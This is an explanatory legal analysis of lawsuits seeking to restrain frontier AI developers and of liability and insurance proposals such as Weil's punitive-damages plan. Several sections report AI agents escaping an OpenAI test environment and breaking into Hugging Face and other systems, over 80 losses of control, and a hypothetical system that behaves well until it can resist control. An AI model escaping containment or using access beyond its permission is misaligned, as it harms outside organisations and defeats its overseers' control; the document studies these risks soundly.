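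Advocacy groups' best precedent is a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling. A doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals, and the court held that the time counted as lost money or property. For such spending to count, a group must have had its mission before the dispute, the practice it challenges must threaten that mission, and the spending must be separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

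Public Citizen works on many subjects, so it can say that AI incidents diverted its staff from other work. The Alliance for Secure AI will have more trouble arguing this, because the companies can reply that a group set up to campaign about AI would have spent the money on AI campaigning anyway. One plaintiff with standing is normally enough for a case to proceed. But each defendant's conduct must also have caused the loss, which again makes the claims against Google, Meta and SpaceX the weakest.

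Nonprofits have reason to sue in state court, because in 2024 the US Supreme Court held that a group cannot gain standing in federal court merely by spending money to oppose a defendant's conduct.

A federal case has already failed in this way. A Hawaii lawyer named Hunt, who represented himself, asked for urgent intervention against what he called imminent and potentially irreversible harm from OpenAI's systems. MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reports that OpenAI called the dispute a political question, which courts must leave to elected officials. The judge in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2025) dismissed the claims and gave Hunt a limited chance to rewrite them. The judge cited rulings that neither expertise nor a general concern gives someone the right to sue. The dismissal left the political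 question argument undecided, so OpenAI can use it again.

### Do warnings prove an imminent harm?

The nonprofits quote the companies' leaders at length. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, wrote that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity".

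Courts generally require a threatened harm to be close as well as serious, and these statements give little idea of when the harm would occur. Amodei's 25% has no date. If the risk were spread evenly over 20 years, it would come to about 1.4% a year, far below the "highly probable" harm that most courts require before they forbid an activity in advance. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and OpenAI can point out that eleven years have passed. The warnings are also opinions. A judge may accept them as sincere and still find that nobody has explained how a particular model would cause the disaster.

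The plaintiffs have much better evidence for a more modest claim, that the conduct will probably continue or happen again. They have to show this because injunctions are meant to prevent future wrongs. More than 80 losses of control are strong evidence for it. OpenAI also said in September that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as its technology develops, which is close to predicting further trouble.

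A court's order has to match the wrong, however, and a risk of further break-ins justifies an order to contain the agents. To win a freeze on development, the plaintiffs would have to prove that containment cannot work. The nonprofits argue this, and their best evidence may be OpenAI's test in September, when its agents found flaws the company had not known about. OpenAI will say the same test shows that its process works, because it found the flaws and fixed them before training resumed.

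### Can building a model be a nuisance?

California's nuisance claim fits OpenAI better than it fitted the paint makers. The courts that rejected nuisance claims over lead paint and opioids objected that the companies no longer controlled the product when it did harm. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were running on its own systems. If the judge treats the case like one about a leaking factory, which is the kind of case nuisance law has traditionally dealt with, the state does not need to show that OpenAI promoted a hazardous use of something it sold, as the California lead paint test requires.

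The public right is harder to identify. An intrusion into one company's computers wrongs that company, which can sue for itself, and OpenAI will probably compare Hugging Face to a single landowner on a polluted river. California answers that the agents also reached code databases that countless applications depend on, and that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet. The notices to more than 100 organizations help the state, because California's statute makes a nuisance public if it affects a considerable number of people at once.

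This theory covers running a model, but it does not obviously cover training one, which harms nobody if the model stays contained. In practice the two overlap, because a model in reinforcement learning acts in order to learn, and its training environment may have a route to the outside. A court could therefore regulate some training as a nuisance. It would most naturally order the developer to cut off the model's internet access during training, a step OpenAI says it has taken.

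### Speech, state lines and technical policy

The companies may argue that software is speech and that an order against training would censor research. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that computer code is speech, but upheld an injunction against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs because the order addressed what the program did. The same reasoning should allow an order to contain AI agents. Florida's demand that ChatGPT stop using human-like language is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it concerns the words themselves.

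Location limits a Florida lawsuit more than a California one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, whose courts can issue orders about their conduct anywhere. SpaceX is based in Texas and can argue that California law does not govern training elsewhere. Florida is suing in its own courts under its own consumer protection law, but OpenAI does not need Florida to build a model. A Florida judge could more easily keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI complies than stop the company from training. Losing a state with about 7% of the country's population would be expensive for OpenAI, but probably less expensive than halting training while its rivals continued.

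The nonprofits' hardest problem may be the terms of the injunction, which must be clear enough to follow because a company that disobeys can be held in contempt. The order would have to define the "most advanced" models. A judge could borrow the threshold from a 2025 California law, which defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but a company could then make a stronger model with less computing. The order would also have to specify what ends the freeze.

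California courts can decline to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would make the judge do a regulator's job. In 2007 an appeals court turned away a suit over nursing home staffing on that ground, and staffing is a much simpler subject than frontier AI. The companies can also point out that legislators have already chosen rules for frontier models, and that those rules don't include a freeze. Condon reported that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" the week OpenAI announced its pause. Many judges would hesitate to slow the whole industry in an ordinary civil case.

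Florida's proposal partly avoids this difficulty, because a third party would approve the safeguards and the judge would not have to design them. But someone would still have to choose the third party and tell it what standard to apply, and researchers do not agree on one. California's request is the easiest for a judge to handle, because the state accuses OpenAI of breaking the company's own published policies, and courts often order companies to follow such policies.

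### Warnings as evidence

Plaintiffs in the tobacco cases needed forty years and some 35 million pages of documents to prove what the companies knew, whereas anyone suing an AI developer can quote its chief executive's public statements about the risks. A party's own statements are normally admissible against it, and these help to prove that the company could have foreseen this kind of harm. They also help to prove actual knowledge, which California's lead paint test requires.

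The warnings prove only general knowledge. To show that anyone at OpenAI knew in July that this particular environment would leak, California needs records from the weeks before the attack.

Candor therefore creates legal risk, and a careful lawyer may now advise executives to say less. Reporting incidents creates the same risk. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing unexpected behavior by its models, and within weeks plaintiffs were listing such incidents in court papers. Meta cut back its internal research after a leak exposed it. If an AI company responded the same way, the public would know less about the risks, which is a drawback of these suits even if they succeed.

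Companies preparing to sell shares to the public cannot stay completely silent about their main risks, because securities law requires them to disclose those risks. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, warned in its filing that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. Such a warning protects a company from investors who might later claim they weren't told of the risk. The nonprofits quoted the warning two days after Anthropic filed it.

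AI executives' openness about risk also makes their companies' internal documents less likely to cause outrage. Tobacco companies' documents did so because the companies had spent decades denying what the documents proved. A memo in which an AI executive worries about human extinction would surprise nobody, since executives have said the same in public. Any political effect of those warnings has come without discovery in a lawsuit.

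Discovery could still embarrass a company by exposing a gap between what it promised and what it did, which makes California's case more like the tobacco suits than the nonprofits' case is. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to describe every incident it knew of. A judge can now order OpenAI to produce more. OpenAI will have a better reason for secrecy than the tobacco companies had, because a detailed account of how agents escaped could help attackers, and the court may let the state's lawyers see documents that the public cannot. In that case, the documents could help the state win without causing the public reaction that followed the tobacco disclosures.

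### The suit against slowing down

Ten days before Florida filed its motion, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for the opposite reason. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money. The Sherman Act forbids such agreements even if the companies don't fix prices, and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

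The subscribers must prove that an agreement existed. In 2007 the US Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors is not enough without facts suggesting they arranged it. Similar interviews by several executives are weaker evidence still. The report that Altman had discussed a coordinated pause appeared a week before the suit, but it described an idea he raised with his own staff, and reaching a consensus with rivals looked difficult. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, which suggests he did not think they had already made a deal. Asking the government to impose a slowdown is also protected, for the same reason the tobacco settlement survived.

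An actual agreement among AI companies to stop training would carry much more antitrust risk. Engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings, and in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right. Under that ruling, AI companies that privately agreed to stop training could not defend themselves by proving that the pause made everyone safer. They could obey a court order without that risk, because each company would be following a judge's instructions rather than agreeing with its rivals. An executive who wants the whole industry to slow down therefore has some reason to hope that the nonprofits win, even though the company's lawyers will have to argue against them.

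## Making AI companies liable for catastrophes

The pending suits ask judges to control how AI companies build their models. Some legal scholars would instead let the companies decide and charge them for the risk. Ordinary damages do not cover the full risk when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $300 billion trains a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only $30 million. If the catastrophe leaves no working court, the developer pays nothing.

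Insurance could narrow this gap if insurers sold enough of it. But Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to sell enough (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic also said its current policies might not be sufficient (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

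OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks by 2025 and was considering using investors' money to pay claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Semafor noted that sources disputed the figure. Even if the figure is right, it is 0.003% of $10 trillion.

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, has the best-known plan for making AI companies liable for catastrophes. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay for a possible catastrophe in advance, through lawsuits over smaller accidents that courts can still handle. The plan combines strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages.

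Strict liability matters because a negligence plaintiff has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law doesn't count a decision not to build the model as such a precaution. A developer that followed every known safety practice could therefore create a serious risk and owe nothing. Courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when people take care. *Your AI Breaks It?*, also by Weil, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If judges added frontier AI to the list, a developer would have to pay for the physical harm its models cause to outsiders, however careful it had been.

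Judges might refuse to apply this rule. In 1990 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, declined to apply it to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail, because careful handling could have prevented the spill. OpenAI could argue that care would also have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If California proved that OpenAI sealed its test environment badly, that would strengthen OpenAI's argument. State legislatures could settle the question by statute.

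Under the insurance requirement, a company would need a policy before it trained or released an advanced model, and the required coverage would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. The insurer may take the risk more seriously than the company's executives do.

Punitive damages would cover the risks that nobody can insure. A jury would first compensate the victim of an accident, then estimate how much worse the same conduct could have turned out and add the expected cost of those outcomes. The goal, as Weil states it in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

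### Working the sum

If a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that a court can deal with and a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected uninsured loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion. Because the company would face a lawsuit only one time in a hundred, each accident would have to cost it an extra $100 billion to account for that loss.

extra damages = chance of catastrophe × uninsurable loss ÷ chance of a compensable accident

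If 10,000 developers took the same risk, about 100 would have an accident and one would cause the catastrophe. The 100 would pay $100 billion each, or $10 trillion in total, which is the full cost of the catastrophe.

| Chance of a compensable accident | Chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe | Extra damages per accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | $10 billion |
| 1% | 0.01% | $100 billion |
| 1% | 0.1% | $1 trillion |
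| 10% | 0.01% | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | $1 trillion |

The formula assumes that every accident leads to a successful lawsuit. If victims win only half the time, the award has to double. It also assumes that the company can pay, that the court knows both probabilities, and that the accident is related to the catastrophe.

Weil would make the size of the punitive damages depend on whether preventing the harm would also make a catastrophe less likely. Fixing a chatbot that gives bad tax advice would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so the bad advice should attract few punitive damages. An agent's escape from a test environment should attract more, if the cheapest way to prevent it would also make a disaster less likely. Without this condition, companies could spend their money preventing small accidents and leave the large risk untouched. Even with it, courts would face difficult cases.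 For example, cutting off a model's internet access prevents break-ins during training but does nothing about what the model might do after release.

### Could a court measure the risk?

In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil gives the example of a system with a 0.01% risk of a disaster that kills a million people and a 0.0001% risk of wiping out humanity. The expected deaths are 100 from the smaller disaster and about 8,000 from extinction. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the company would owe about $1 billion for the first risk and $80 billion for the second, whose probability is harder to estimate.

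Each side would call experts, and the jury would choose a number. Weil notes that juries already put a price on pain and suffering, and that they need only be right on average, because a company responds to what it expects to pay. Jurors would not have to estimate the overall chance that AI causes extinction, only the risk that the company should have seen in this system when it decided to go ahead. The way the system failed would be evidence of that risk.

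Because a company cannot pay more than it has, jury awards that are too high do not fully offset awards that are too low. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, but half of juries award $10 billion and the other half $190 billion. The average award is correct, but a company that can pay at most $100 billion would pay only $55 billion on average. Inaccurate awards therefore weaken the deterrent even when they are correct on average.

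In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a larger risk would make companies more careful. Such accidents may be hard to find, and the damages would give a company a very noisy signal about what to fix.

### Could a company pay?

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026. That would cover one $100 billion award, but the company had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Even with that money, it would not have enough cash for two such awards. If a developer has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage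 but can pay only $50 billion, its expected loss is $500 million, half the expected damage.

The scheme works least well when the risk of catastrophe is highest. If a court agreed that a $10 trillion catastrophe and an accident each had a 1% chance of happening, the company would owe $10 trillion in extra damages for each accident, which is more than any company could pay.

The constitutional limit on punitive damages is probably a more immediate obstacle than the money. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. At nine to one, a $100 billion award would require an accident that caused about $11 billion in damage. Weil understands that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, so the nine-to-one ratio would block the full award in nearly all of the small accidents that his plan relies on.

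The best precedent for Weil's rule is a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages over an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in 2007, in a suit by a smoker's widow, the Court ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the case. Weil's rule would charge a company for harm that nearly everyone alive could have suffered but did not, and almost none of those people would be part of the case.

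Current law reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil accepts that courts could not drop that requirement for AI alone and thinks legislation is more likely to change it. Unlike courts, legislatures could relax the requirement and warn companies in advance, but they could not override the constitutional limits on punitive damages.

### Negligence, races and missing warnings

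Ordinary negligence law already exposes developers to large claims. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024), in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, advise developers that skipping the industry's best safety practices, such as rigorous testing and safeguards against misuse, may greatly increase their exposure. They also stress that the law is uncertain, because it differs between states and courts have decided few AI cases. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many scholars expect negligence to be nearly impossible to prove when nobody can explain why a system acted as it did. This is less of a problem when a person made the mistake, for example by leaving a test environment connected to the internet.

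Ramakrishnan, with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, has also argued that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulators write proper rules. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He told Filan that no regulator yet knows which steps would make an advanced model safe, and that liability leaves the companies, which know the most, to find out. He would also welcome safety rules, as long as complying with them did not protect a company from lawsuits.

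Weil wants a developer that sees even a one in a million chance of extinction to consider waiting six months for better safety tools. Each company would decide alone whether to pause. In a race, a company that values being first at $50 billion will not wait to avoid an expected charge of $1 billion. On Weil's reasoning it should go ahead, because the benefit exceeds the estimated risk. Advocates of a pause mostly think the risk is far higher than 0.01%, so for them the value of liability depends on whether juries would agree.

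Liability also does not cover some of the ways companies make a race more dangerous. Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its model, which helps weaker rivals catch up and leads the companies in front to hurry and take less care. No court could reasonably hold that developer liable for any resulting harm.

He also concedes that the plan works badly if catastrophes come without smaller accidents first, or if executives expect them to. If an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist control, courts would have no earlier harm to punish. The insurance requirement is meant for that situation, because a company would have to satisfy an insurer before anything went wrong.

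### Who would insure it?

If a company needed liability insurance to train AI models, insurers could in effect pause its training by refusing to cover it. A requirement of $10 trillion in cover would stop training because no insurer could sell that much, while OpenAI might already meet a requirement of $300 million. How far the law restrained the industry would therefore depend on the amount the legislature chose.

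Insurers sometimes make their customers safer. An Institute for Law & AI article gives the example of a homeowner who fireproofs a house. This also protects the neighbors, which brings the homeowner no benefit but does benefit an insurer that covers the whole street. The usual objection is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks once they are insured. The article accepts this danger but finds that insurers can still reduce harm where people had too little reason to be careful without insurance.

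The effect of an insurance requirement depends on its design. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues against a broad, shallow mandate that makes many AI companies insure against many kinds of small accident. Large companies can also insure themselves through a subsidiary, called a captive, so no outside insurer judges their risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurance against hacking took roughly 20 years to mature, and that insurers still cannot check their customers' security well enough to improve it.

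Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability could harm the people it is supposed to protect, because it greatly increases the cost of insuring against injury. This argument seems more persuasive for everyday accidents involving AI products, where the buyers would pay the higher price, than for catastrophes, where the victims may never have bought anything from the company.

### The nuclear model

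In the 1950s, private insurers would cover a nuclear reactor accident for only $60 million, and companies were unwilling to build reactors without more protection. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

Today each large reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses. No accident has come close to the limit. Insurers paid about $71 million over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978.

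Trout (2024) recommends a version of this for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", up to a limit, and nobody else would be liable. Limiting the claims and directing them all at one company would make them easier to insure. Trout answers the objection that a cap encourages risk-taking by pointing out that a company's assets already limit what it pays. That answer works only if the cap is close to what the company could afford. A $16 billion cap would cover 0.16% of a $10 trillion loss, and Anthropic had about eight times the capped amount in cash.

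In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout suggests that the government insure the largest risks and charge developers according to the danger they pose. This fee has an advantage over Weil's damages because companies would pay it whether or not an accident happens, and before a catastrophe could close the courts. But the agency setting the fee would have to estimate the same probabilities as a jury, and companies would lobby it for low estimates.

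A Lawfare article proposes "shared residual liability," under which frontier AI developers would jointly cover damages that the responsible company could not pay. Each developer would then have a reason to monitor how carefully its rivals worked.

Congress passed the nuclear law to get reactors built, without waiting for insurers to be satisfied that the reactors were safe. If insurers refused to cover frontier AI, Congress might again take over the risk, which would remove much of the pressure that Weil wants insurers to apply.

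### What American lawmakers have proposed

No American legislature has adopted Weil's system, but several bills would expand or limit AI companies' liability.

| Measure | Stage | What it would do, or does |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Treat AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general sue in federal court |
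| RISE Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Protect developers from suits over professionals' use of their tools if they publish technical details |
| Illinois SB 3444 | State bill, 2026 | Protect frontier developers from suits over very large harms if they publish safety reports and were not reckless |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Stop defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously |
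| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Weil's strict liability. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the bill has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The AI LEAD Act, by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would help more with cases like the ChatGPT suicides, because courts would no longer have to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

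Under California's AB 316, OpenAI could not defend itself against a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack by arguing that its agents acted on their own, but plaintiffs would still have to prove the rest of their case. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, lets the state seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a thousandth of the $1 billion expected loss in the example above, so the law relies more on publicity than on penalties to deter companies.

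The Illinois bill would protect developers in the cases that matter most to Weil. It covers accidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. These accidents are the most likely to reveal a risk of something worse, and they are large enough to support a big punitive award. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

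The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Amodei recalled in a statement on Anthropic's policies. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their models unlawfully. This proposal resembles the gun makers' liability shield, and it would not protect a company whose own agents broke the law during testing.

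In June, Anthropic (2026) called for federal law to displace state rules on a few subjects, such as the licensing of evaluators. It said that other state claims should survive and that companies should get no immunity or safe harbor for obeying federal rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, doubts how much the company's policy work helps. He judged a draft federal bill it circulated in October to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House proposal, and thought the draft might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now.

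### Europe's new rules

The European Union has gone further on ordinary accidents. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. If the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when one probably exists but the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it.

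The directive covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Only individuals can claim compensation, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. The directive drops a rule that let countries cap a maker's total liability for identical defective products at €70 million or more. Because it compensates people only for harm that has happened, a company would owe nothing under it for a catastrophe that was narrowly avoided.

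In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in lawsuits over AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Under the EU's product liability rules, companies in most member states can defend themselves by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A frontier developer that has publicly warned that its models may escape control will find it hard to use this defense.
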